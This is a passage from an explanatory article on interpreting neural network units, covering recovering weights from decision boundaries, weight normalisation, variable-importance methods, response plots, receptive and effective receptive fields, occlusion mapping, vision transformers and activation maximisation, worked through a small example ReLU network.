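2. It finds more boundary points close to each one and fits a flat hyperplane through them.
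3. It tests points far away on the same hyperplane. If they are all on a boundary as well, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign.
4. For each remaining boundary, it moves along the boundary to where it crosses those already known. The size of each bend gives the weight between the two units, and the bends together settle the missing signs.

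The method assumes that each activation region has a different affine function from its neighbours. The example network breaks this assumption because its output is −0.5 throughout the four regions where c is off. The slope changes along the line x₁ = 0 only where x₂ is greater than 1, so half of a's boundary cannot be detected from the output, and the third step would reject it. A second unit in c's layer could prevent this if it were on in those four regions.

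Rolnick and Körding tested the algorithm on untrained networks and on networks trained either to recognise MNIST digits or to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately, including those with 784 inputs. The number of times it had to run the network rose in proportion to the number of first-layer units. In two-layer networks it also recovered the second layer, except for a small fraction of the weights. Some of these may be impossible to recover, such as a weight between two units that are never on together. Adding noise to the network's outputs makes the method fail.

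So in the favourable cases, the weights and the boundaries contain nearly the same information, but a reader has to work out the boundaries from the weights.

### Putting the weights in a standard form

Some of the obstacles have simple remedies. *Patch seriation to visualize data and model parameters* proposes sorting the rows and columns of a neural network's weight matrix before drawing it. This technique, called seriation, puts similar units next to each other.

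A program can also remove the freedom to rescale by scaling every unit's weight arrow to length 1. It divides the incoming weights and the bias by the arrow's original length and multiplies the outgoing weights by that length. Rolnick and Körding did this to compare their recovered weights with the true ones, and *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) normalises parameters before comparing the activation regions of two networks.

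Dividing a first-layer unit's weights and bias by the length of its weight vector also makes the size of the bias in a weight diagram equal to the distance of the unit's boundary from the origin. For example, the pre-activation 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6 becomes 0.77x₁ − 0.64x₂ + 0.20, so the boundary is 0.20 from the origin. For units in later layers, the distance is still in the space of the previous layer's outputs, not the input space.

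### Multiplying the weights along each path

Rescaling also does not change the products of the weights along each path from an input to the output, which Tzeng and Ma used for their line widths. Garson's method builds on these products. For each input, it adds up the relative contributions defined in the previous section, which ignore signs, over all the hidden units. It then scales the totals to sum to 100%.

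Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, explain that an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The two effects should offset each other, but Garson's method ignores their signs and counts both towards the input's importance. Suppose the products for x₁ are 3 and −3 through two hidden units, and those for x₂ are 1 and 1. Garson's method gives x₁ an importance of 75%. The connection weight approach instead adds the products with their signs, giving 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

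In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested both approaches, along with others common in ecology, on simulated data for which they knew the true importance of each input. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the connection weight approach and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although it was the one ecologists used most.

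That result is good evidence against Garson's method, but signed products can fail too. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

o = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁)

The output is the absolute value of x₁. The two products are 1 and −1, so they sum to zero, even though x₁ is the only input that affects the output. The sum would measure influence exactly if the hidden units passed on their pre-activations unchanged. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes the same point about reading input contributions from a network with linear activation functions. With ReLU units, the two effects never cancel here because only one unit is on at a time.

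Kingston and colleagues' experiment shows that products of weights can be a poor guide to a network's behaviour. They generated a series in which each value depended on those 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise, and trained two networks to predict it. One had only those three inputs and no hidden units, and its weights were close to the true values. The other had the previous 15 values as inputs and two hidden units. Its largest signed sums of products were 3.498 and 3.530, for the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, which play no direct part in the series.

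Yet the two networks had almost the same prediction error, 0.544 and 0.542, and plots of their outputs nearly coincided. Kingston and colleagues concluded that the second network had learned the wrong relationship. But if its output had risen by about 3.5 for every increase of 1 in either of those inputs, its predictions should have been much worse. A likely explanation is that its hidden units were often on the flat parts of their activation curves, where changes in the inputs have little effect. Whether a unit is on a flat part depends on its bias as well as its weights, and the products leave out the biases.

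The same omission makes products useless for finding regions. In the example network, the path from each input to the output has a product of 1. Changing c's bias from −1 to +1 removes three of the seven regions and the decision boundary, but each product is still 1.

Tzeng and Ma did find some support for their adapted version of Garson's method. In a network for finding brain tissue in a scan, with 11 inputs and 20 hidden units, the lines from two inputs, the brightness of the point and the gradient, were too thin to draw. Networks trained without either input did about as well as the full network, while a network trained on only those two had a high error that stopped falling. But the two inputs were unimportant partly because the network could get the same information from the brightness of neighbouring points. When the hidden layer was small, brightness and gradient mattered more than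 the neighbours did.

They also tried to correct for inputs of different sizes by dividing each weight by the input's average over the selected data, but it appears they should have multiplied. If an input averages 0.01 and has a weight of 100, its typical contribution is 0.01 × 100, or 1, while dividing gives 10,000. Their successful removal of four hidden units did not rely on this correction, because they calculated the units' activity at the average input, which multiplies the weights by the averages.

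### Expanded weights

In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues use similar matrix products to study InceptionV1, a convolutional network for recognising images. To connect units several layers apart, they multiply the weight matrices in between and either ignore the activation functions or replace them with the closest linear function. They call the results expanded weights.

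In the example network, the expanded weights from x₁ and x₂ to c are 1 and 1. Together with c's bias, they give x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals c's pre-activation when a and b are both on. At (2, −1), b is off, so the formula gives 0 but the true pre-activation is 1. The expanded weights describe only one of the three pieces of c's boundary, extended to the whole plane.

Expanded weights can still make a unit easier to understand. One unit in InceptionV1 gets its strongest weights from units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. It is hard to tell from these weights what the combination does, but the expanded weights from a layer further back show that the unit responds to a lack of colour in the centre of its patch. They are also useful for skipping bottleneck layers, which compress a lot of information into a few channels and often have units that respond to several unrelated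 things.

Voss and colleagues also give an example where the method fails. Some units in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the fine texture is on. They receive input from units that each detect only one of the two arrangements. Fine texture in a given place turns on some of these input units and suppresses the rest, so the expanded weights for fine texture there cancel out, and it seems to have no effect. The absolute-value network above fails in the same way. One remedy they suggest is to calculate the gradient for a particular input, which takes account of which units are on. In a ReLU network, this gives the correct weights for the activation region containing that input, but the reader needs a separate set for every region.

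### When first-layer weights can be read directly

The first layer doesn't need expanded weights, because its weights already apply to the inputs. In the Hinton panel for unit a, the only white square among the incoming weights is for x₁, and the space for the bias is blank. From this, a reader can work out that the boundary is vertical, passes through the origin and has its "on" side to the right.

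In image networks, each weight can be drawn at the position of the pixel it multiplies. Voss and colleagues note that first-layer weights are easy to understand as images because they connect directly to the red, green and blue channels. Edges and patches of colour in these images show which direction the unit's boundary faces. Later layers have too many channels to draw this way, and each channel is the output of another unit. Voss and colleagues can reduce the channels to three factors, drawn as red, green and blue, but this shows only how the weights are arranged in space. To show what the weights refer to, they label each channel with an image generated to make its unit respond strongly. For a unit that detects cars, images generated from the weights at each position show windows above wheels.

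Even in the first layer, an image of a unit's weights leaves out the bias, so it does not show where the unit's boundary is or whether any real input comes near it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a unit whose weights and bias are all positive is on for every possible image, because its boundary contains only points where at least one pixel value is negative.

One image of weights can also stand for many boundaries. If a convolutional layer moves a 5 by 5 pixel patch over an MNIST digit one pixel at a time, the patch takes 24 × 24, or 576, positions. Each position has its own unit and its own boundary in the 784-dimensional input space, but all 576 units share 25 weights and one bias.

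## Mapping where a unit responds

Another way to find out when a unit responds is to run the network on many inputs and record the unit's output for each one. This works for units in any layer and takes the biases into account.

### Two meanings of "receptive field"

The term "receptive field" can mean either the set of inputs for which a unit responds or the part of an input that can affect the unit, such as a patch of an image. A clearer name for the second is "spatial receptive field". *Two Spirals*, the description of a test problem that Scott Fahlman maintained at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the first meaning. It recommends problems with two inputs because they let you display the receptive field of any unit.

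The two can be very different. Suppose a first-layer unit takes input from all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each either black (0) or white (1). The unit has a weight of 1 from each of 100 pixels that form a figure 7, a weight of −1 from each of the other 684, and a bias of −99.5. Its pre-activation is positive only if those 100 pixels are all white and the others are all black.

This unit's spatial receptive field is the whole image, because changing any pixel changes the pre-activation. But its receptive field contains only one of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images. Raising the bias to −98.5 adds the 784 images that differ from the 7 by one pixel. A unit connected to only one pixel, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, has the smallest possible spatial receptive field but responds to half of all the images.

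### Response plots

If a network has only two inputs, a response plot can show a unit's receptive field directly. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a range for each input and lay a grid of points over the resulting window.
2. Run the network at every point and record the unit's output.
3. Shade each point according to that output.

In the example network, the plot for unit a is blank to the left of the vertical axis and gets steadily darker to the right of it. The plot for b is blank below the horizontal axis and gets darker upwards. These are the outputs of c on a coarse grid:

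| x₂ \ x₁ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nonzero values form an upside-down L, with one arm along the top and the other down the right side. The edge of the L is c's three-piece boundary from the previous section. This shape is not apparent from c's own two weights, because they apply to the outputs of a and b, not to x₁ and x₂.

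The choice of window affects what the map shows. If both inputs run only from −1 to 1, the map leaves out the arms of the L and shows only a triangle in the top right corner. Throughout this window, c's output matches that of a first-layer unit with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1. Unit c is on in an eighth of this window, but in 57% of a window that runs from −3 to 3. The grid can also miss any feature narrower than the gap between its points.

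Shading a plot by a ReLU unit's pre-activation shows how close the unit is to turning on. Shading by its output does not, because the output is zero wherever the unit is off. If the shades run from the lowest to the highest value in each plot, the rescaling that changed unit a's Hinton diagram leaves its response plot unchanged, but a unit whose output barely varies can look as active as any other.

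A grid with 100 values per input has 10,000 points for two inputs, a million for three, and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

### Two spirals and TensorFlow Playground

Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation proposed the two-spirals problem as a hard test for networks. The network has to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to, given 194 training points. Each spiral circles the origin three times. In *Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart*, Lang and Witbrock (1989) used a network with three hidden layers of five units. Each unit received the two inputs and the outputs of all earlier layers, which gave the network 138 weights and biases. With standard training, it learned the task in an average of 20,000 passes through the data.

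Lang and Witbrock made a response plot of the result, and Fahlman and Lebiere (1991) compared it with one of their own in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*. Fahlman and Lebiere's method adds hidden units one at a time and freezes each new unit's incoming weights. A unit's response plot therefore never changes once the unit is in place, whereas in ordinary training all the plots keep changing. The paper shows two pictures for each step in the growth of a network with 12 hidden units, one of the network's output so far and one of the receptive field of the unit about to be added. White means a strongly positive response, black strongly negative, and grey close to zero.

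The trained network classified all 194 points correctly. Its plot followed the spirals smoothly for about one and a half turns from the centre but became lumpy farther out, where the training points are sparser. By the formula for the points, neighbours on one spiral are about 1.3 apart at the outer end, while the other spiral is only 1 away. The lumps lie between the training points, so checking the network's answers on those points would not have revealed them.

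*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a program that runs in a web browser and trains small networks with two inputs. It draws each unit as a box in a network diagram and puts the unit's response plot inside the box, so the user can also see how the unit fits into the network, which a response plot alone does not show. Curves between the boxes show the weights by their colour and thickness. A larger plot on the right shows the network's output. When the user moves the mouse over a unit, that unit's plot appears there instead, with the data points on top.

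In many of these networks, the plots become more complex from left to right. First-layer units have straight boundaries, and later units combine these into curved or enclosed shapes. If the user adds inputs such as x₁² or x₁x₂, a first-layer unit's boundary can be a circle or another curve in the plane of x₁ and x₂, although it is still flat in the space of all its inputs.

The display also makes some problems visible. In one network, several first-layer units had already learned essentially the whole classification, so the later layers were redundant. Another network had failed to learn after many passes through the data. Its plots had harsh contrasts, its connections were very thick, and its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was at its maximum. Smilkov and colleagues believe that the plots help people build a mental model of how networks work, but their evidence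 comes from teaching and users' reactions, not from a controlled comparison.

### How much of an image can affect a unit

The size of a unit's spatial receptive field in a convolutional network depends only on how the layers are connected, which two numbers describe for each layer. The kernel size k is the width of the patch of the previous layer that feeds each unit, and the stride s is the number of positions by which the patches of neighbouring units are shifted.

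Suppose each unit in layer l − 1 has a spatial receptive field r(l − 1) pixels wide. A unit in layer l receives input from k(l) of these units in a row. The first covers r(l − 1) pixels, and each of the other k(l) − 1 extends the field by the distance between neighbouring units, measured in pixels of the image. That distance is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. So

r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l − 1)

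where r(0) = 1, because a pixel covers only itself. For three layers with 3 × 3 kernels and strides of 1, 2 and 1:

- r(1) = 1 + 2 = 3
- r(2) = 3 + 2 × 1 = 5
- r(3) = 5 + 2 × 1 × 2 = 9

The stride of 2 in the second layer doubles what the third layer adds to the field, but does not widen the second layer's own field. Pooling layers, which summarise small patches by their average or largest value, affect the field in the same way as convolutional layers. A fully connected layer extends the field to the whole image. For units near the edge of the image, part of the field may fall outside the image.

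### The effective receptive field

The formula gives the largest area that can affect a unit, but the pixels in this area do not all matter equally. In the three-layer example, assume that all the weights are 1 and there are no activation functions. From left to right, the nine pixels in one row then have 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 routes to the unit. Raising a pixel's value by 1 raises the unit's output by that pixel's number of routes. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 25 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

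Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the term "effective receptive field" for the region of pixels with a non-negligible influence on a unit. (Confusingly, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the same term for every pixel that could possibly influence the unit, which is the area the formula gives.) They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient, the rate at which the unit's output changes as the pixel changes slightly. The procedure uses backpropagation, the calculation that finds gradients during training:

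1. Run the network on an image.
2. Set the gradient to 1 at the central unit of the output layer and to 0 at every other unit in that layer.
3. Pass this gradient back through the network to the pixels.
4. Repeat with other images and average the results.

They proved that in many cases the map has the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the middle of the field. In the simplest case, a network has n layers with stride 1, kernels k wide and equal weights. A route from a pixel to the unit shifts sideways by one of k equally likely steps at each layer, so its total shift is the sum of n independent steps. By the central limit theorem, such sums approach a Gaussian, here with a standard deviation of

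√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 3 × 3 kernels, the effective width is 2.6 pixels for 10 layers and 5.2 for 40, while the full field widens from 21 pixels to 81. Quadrupling the depth therefore makes the full field about four times as wide but only doubles the effective width.

The proof covers networks without activation functions and, under further assumptions, ReLU networks with random weights. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with such networks, the effective width grew in proportion to n⁰·⁵⁶, close to the predicted n⁰·⁵. The exact widths depend on the cutoff used. Luo and colleagues counted pixels with more than 4.55% of the centre's influence and described this cutoff as two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations.

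Luo and colleagues also measured the effective fields of two networks before and after training. A network that labelled street scenes had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training. A network for small images had a theoretical field of 74 × 74 pixels, larger than the 32 × 32 image, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. Both networks used skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make effective fields smaller. Strides above 1 make effective fields larger.

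A gradient describes only what happens when a pixel changes slightly. In the example network, c is off at (0.5, 0.25) and both of its gradients are zero there, although raising x₁ to 1 would turn c on. The gradient also depends on which units are on, so different inputs can give different maps.

*A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) mapped the effective field at individual points for a network that smooths images while preserving edges. The field was always small at points on a strong edge. At points away from any edge, it grew as the user asked for more smoothing and stayed mostly within the outline of the object. An average over all points would hide this difference, which is central to what the network does.

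### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion mapping uses large changes instead of small ones. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used it to compare two networks with the same design. ImageNet-CNN recognises objects, and Places-CNN recognises scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores. For each unit, the procedure was:

1. Run the network on 200,000 images and select those that make the unit respond most strongly.
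2. Make about 5,000 copies of each selected image, each with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels covering a different place. The places are 3 pixels apart.
3. Run the network on every copy and record how much the unit's response changes. The changes form a map of the image.
4. Shift each map so that its centre is the location where the unit responded most strongly, and average the maps.

The formula for spatial receptive fields gives the third column of the table below. The last two columns give the average widths that Zhou and colleagues measured. All widths are in pixels.

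| Layer | Kernel, stride | Theoretical width | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11, 4 | 11 | | |
| pool1 | 3, 2 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| conv2 | 5, 1 | 51 | | |
| pool2 | 3, 2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 3, 1 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 3, 1 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| conv5 | 3, 1 | 163 | | |
| pool5 | 3, 2 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

By the last of these layers, the measured field covers only about 14% of the theoretical area. Field widths are nearly the same in the two networks even though they learned different tasks, which suggests that a network's design largely determines the widths. Individual units vary more, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in pool5. These results agree with Luo and colleagues', and the two methods have different weaknesses, so the gap between theoretical and actual fields is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

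Occlusion takes far more computation than a gradient map. Mapping one unit with ten selected images takes about 50,000 runs of the network. The map also covers only images that already activate the unit strongly, and the patch may add something that changes the response.

Covering one part of an image at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. In the example network, the input (2, 2) belongs to class 1. If we cover either value by setting it to 0, the class stays 1. It changes only if we cover both. Someone who covered one value at a time and recorded only the class would conclude that neither value mattered.

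Neither method shows which pattern the unit responds to within its field. For that, researchers look for the unit's preferred inputs.

### Networks with large kernels

A designer who wants a wide effective field can use larger kernels instead of more layers. In Luo and colleagues' formula, the width grows almost in proportion to the kernel size but only with the square root of the number of layers. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) tested this with RepLKNet, a network whose kernels are up to 31 pixels wide. The paper compared two versions of RepLKNet with two ResNets, a common type of network with skip connections and mostly 3 × 3 kernels. The table shows how much of the image a central rectangle must cover to contain a given share of the total influence, averaged over 50 images.

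| Network | 20% of influence | 50% of influence | 99% of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

If every pixel had the same influence, the figures would be 20%, 50% and 99%, so influence in RepLKNet-31 is spread fairly evenly. Increasing the depth from 101 layers to 152 made little difference near the centre of the field.

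A wider field helps with some tasks more than others. When the RepLKNet kernels grew from 3 × 3 to as large as 31 × 31, accuracy at classifying whole images rose from 82.1% to 83.1%, while scores for labelling each pixel of a scene rose from 46.1 to 49.2 out of 100. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) found that nine layers with 13 × 13 kernels were enough in one part of a network, and recommended small kernels for any further layers.

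In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) argue that the shape of the receptive field matters as well as its size. In the maps of two large-kernel networks, they found strong influence at unexpected positions or nearly equal influence at different distances, instead of a smooth, bell-shaped decline from the centre. Their network combines kernels 7, 9 and 11 pixels wide to widen the field while keeping the bell shape. Its small version classified 84.2% of images correctly, compared with 83.2% for one of the large-kernel networks. But Wang and Xi built it on the InternImage design, which already reached 83.5%, so the shape of the field cannot account for the whole difference.

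Large kernels are also hard to train. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to common training methods such as Adam, which change every weight by about the same amount at each step. The inputs to a kernel are mostly positive, so all its weights tend to move in the same direction. One step can shift the output of a 31 × 31 kernel 961 times as far as that of a 1 × 1 kernel. Ding and colleagues store each kernel as a sum of cosine patterns, one of which is flat and controls the kernel's average. This reduces the factor from 961 to 31 and raised the accuracy of one large-kernel network by 0.79 percentage points.

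### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which update every patch's list with information from the other patches and compute weights that determine how much comes from each. Any patch can affect any other after a single layer, so the theoretical receptive field is always the whole image, and the formula for convolutional networks does not help.

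*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, measured attention distance instead. This is the average distance between an image patch and the patches that a head draws on, weighted by how much the head takes from each. Even in the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image while others stayed close to the patch. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues confirmed this mixture using 5,000 images in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). They found that large transformers trained on less data did not develop the short-range heads and performed much worse.

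Raghu and colleagues also mapped effective receptive fields. In ResNets, these grew gradually with each layer. Transformers had larger fields in the lower layers, which became much more global about halfway through the network. The fields still depended strongly on the patch at the centre, because skip connections carry each patch's own information forward. When Raghu and colleagues measured the fields just before the skip connections rejoined, this dependence was much weaker. The bright spot at the centre of such a map may therefore reflect the skip connections more than the attention heads.

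In a convolutional network, the wiring makes theoretical receptive fields grow with depth, but in a transformer the growth has to come from training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained transformers on retinal waves, patterns of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. Before training, the gradient maps were much the same in every layer. After training, they grew steadily broader from one layer to the next.

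Comparing maps from different papers is risky because the procedures vary. Raghu and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient and averaged over 32 images. *VisionHOPE* (2026) kept only positive activations and positive gradients, and averaged over 50,000 images. A pixel that lowers the unit's response when brightened therefore counts in the first kind of map but not in the second. In *VisionHOPE*, the maps for the transformer DeiT-S were still concentrated around the centre, even though the model has access to the whole image.

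### Where the unit sends its output

Even a complete map of a unit's responses may not reveal its function. In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out the curvature of smooth surfaces from their shading. Many hidden units developed receptive fields like those of cells in the visual cortex that physiologists had interpreted as detectors of bars or edges, but in this network the units helped to measure curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that understanding a unit also requires knowing its projective field, which consists of the units it sends output to and the strengths of those connections.

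A unit's response plot doesn't show how the unit affects the network's output. Suppose the output of the example network is 0.5 − c instead of c − 0.5. Unit c still has the same L-shaped response plot, but a strong response from c now puts the input in class 0 instead of class 1. If the weight from c to the output is zero, the plot is again the same, but c has no effect on the output.

A similar problem can arise when researchers study many units together. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria examined a network with 300 hidden units that had learned to pronounce 2,998 English words. He grouped the words by how similar their patterns of hidden activity were. The network pronounced "give", "gibe", "pint" and "tint" correctly, but "give" was grouped with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as if the network had missed the exceptions to the usual spelling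 rules. Bullinaria points out that such methods ignore the output weights and so treat all hidden units as equally important. He suggests looking at the hidden activity along the directions defined by the output weights.

TensorFlow Playground shows part of a unit's projective field, because it draws the unit's outgoing connections as lines next to its response plot. Rescaling a unit changes the thickness of these lines without changing what the network computes, so a thin line doesn't necessarily mean that the unit has little effect. To judge the effect, a reader needs the scale of the response plot as well as the thickness of the line.

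## Finding and generating the inputs a unit prefers

A response plot is practical only when a unit's inputs vary along two or three dimensions. For a unit deep inside an image network, researchers usually look instead at its preferred inputs, which are those that make it respond strongly. They can search for these in a dataset or generate them from scratch. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes both methods and applies the second to networks with three hidden layers.

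### Ranking a dataset

The search takes three steps:

1. Run the network on every input in the dataset and record the unit's response. A unit of a convolutional layer responds separately at every position in the image, so researchers often average over the positions.
2. Sort the inputs by response.
3. Display the highest few, often nine.

One pass through the data finds the top inputs for every unit in the network, and those inputs are real images. The four inputs tabulated for the example network in the first section can serve as a tiny dataset. Unit c's responses to (1, 1), (2, −1), (0.5, 0.25) and (−3, 1.2) are 1, 1, 0 and 0.2, so the first two tie for first place. Unit c can respond when x₁ is negative, as it does to the third-place input, (−3, 1.2), but the top two alone might suggest that it needs a positive x₁, because both have one.

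Erhan and colleagues saw two problems with ranking inputs. Nobody knows how many inputs to keep, and it is hard to tell what the chosen inputs have in common or which part of each one matters. If nine chosen images all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to faces, eyes or fur. More photographs of dogs would not show which, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces.

### Generating an input by gradient ascent

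The second method, activation maximisation, changes an input little by little to increase the unit's response. Erhan and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Start with an image whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image so that its length as a vector equals the average for the dataset.
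5. Repeat from the second step until the pre-activation stops rising noticeably.

Without the rescaling, the pre-activation of a first-layer unit could grow without limit, because doubling the image doubles the weighted sum. Among images of a fixed length, the one with the largest weighted sum points in the same direction as the weights. The procedure therefore only reproduces the picture of the weights for first-layer units, and is mainly useful for later layers.

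For unit c, the result of gradient ascent depends heavily on the starting point. The table gives the result after ten steps, each adding 0.1 times the gradient of c's output, without rescaling.

| Start | Gradient at the start | After ten steps | Change in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) | stays at 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 to 3 |
| (−1, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2.5) | 0.5 to 1.5 |
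| (1.5, −1) | (1, 0) | (2.5, −1) | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first start never moves because c is off there. Maximising the pre-activation instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, fixes this. At (0.2, 0.2) the gradient of c's pre-activation is (1, 1), which points towards the region where c is on. But from (−1, −1), ascent stalls whether we maximise the activation or the pre-activation, because a and b are off too.

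The other three starts lead in three different directions, even with rescaling. The points (−1, 1.5) and (1.5, −1) both have length 1.80. If every step ends by restoring that length, the first start approaches (0, 1.80) and the second approaches (1.80, 0), each with a response of 0.80. A start at (1, 1) ends at (1.27, 1.27), with a response of 1.55, the highest possible at that length. The start at (−1, 1.5) does not reach this maximum because each step increases only x₂. Rescaling then shrinks x₁ towards zero but never makes it positive, so unit a stays off and contributes nothing to the gradient.

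Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest response. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each pattern on all the units and found that it mostly activated the unit it came from. Their networks were small and were trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They used sigmoid units, whose gradient is never exactly zero. Units in larger image networks do not always respond mainly to one pattern.

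### Making the image recognisable

In larger networks, plain gradient ascent usually produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the noise to layers with strides above 1 and pooling layers, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They describe three kinds of regularisation, meaning extra constraints that favour more natural images:

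- Frequency penalties discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also remove genuine edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step. A pattern that works only at one exact position then gains little.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can produce or considers likely.

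Learned priors give the most realistic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the generator. A generator trained only on images of dogs with two eyes may add the second eye even when the unit responds to one.

Olah and colleagues also changed how the program represents the image. They described it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled so that each frequency has equal energy, and removed the usual correlations between colours. This changes the direction of steepest ascent, and so which of the best images the search reaches, but not which images are best. The pictures looked better and developed faster.

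"Feature Visualization" uses 2,560 steps of the training method Adam, with a learning rate of 0.05, for most of its images. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Making nine images for one unit therefore takes 23,040 runs forwards and backwards through the network. The network studied, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has roughly seven thousand units, so nine images for each would take about 160 million of these runs. Ranking all 1.28 million ImageNet training images for every unit takes 1.28 million forward runs in total.

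The image also depends on what is maximised, which can be a unit's activation at one position, its average over all positions, or the score for a class. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the score before the network converts it to a probability. The probability of "dog" also rises when the scores for other classes fall, so maximising it can produce an image without a dog.

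### Between real images and extreme ones

Searching a dataset and unrestricted ascent are two ends of a range. The search returns natural images that may not activate the unit very strongly, and ascent finds strong activation far from any natural image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this compromise into a formula. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the unit's response, they draw images from the distribution

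q(x) = p(x) × exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly to favour high responses and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with the same average response, q is the closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

The four inputs of the example network, assumed equally likely, show how this differs from a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.1 on c's response keeps three inputs, including (−3, 1.2). A cutoff of 0.3 excludes (−3, 1.2), the only one of the four that shows c can respond when x₁ is negative. With β = 1, the two inputs with response 1 get about 35% each, (−3, 1.2) gets 16%, and the input with no response gets 13%. Raising β to 2 lowers the share of (−3, 1.2) to about 9% but doesn't remove it.

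In a two-dimensional simulation with an average response of 6, a cutoff moved 42% of the probability and the formula moved 31%. Nobody can list the probability of every natural image, so for a real network Zhou, Luo and colleagues steer a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, towards images with a high response. The diffusion model supplies p, so the warning about learned priors applies here too.

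*VITAL* (2025) still uses gradient ascent, but adjusts the generated image until the distribution of responses inside the network matches that produced by real images. The paper reports that, in a test with 58 people, its images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. It also reports that the target network assigned them to the right class more often than images from MACO, a 2023 method.

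### One unit, many preferred inputs

However the image was made, it is only one of the inputs the unit responds to. In the example network, c's response is exactly 1 at (1, 1), (2, −3), (−5, 2) and every other point where the outputs of a and b add up to 2. These points form a line with three pieces, the same shape as c's boundary but farther out: a slanted segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0), a half-line down from (2, 0) and a half-line left from (0, 2). Someone shown only (1, 1) could not tell that lowering x₂ to −3 and raising x₁ to 2 would leave the response unchanged.

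To get more variety, Olah and colleagues generate several images at once and add a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from each other. For each image, the program makes a table of how strongly every pair of channels responds together, where a channel is the set of units that share the same weights at different positions. The entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (response of i) × (response of j)

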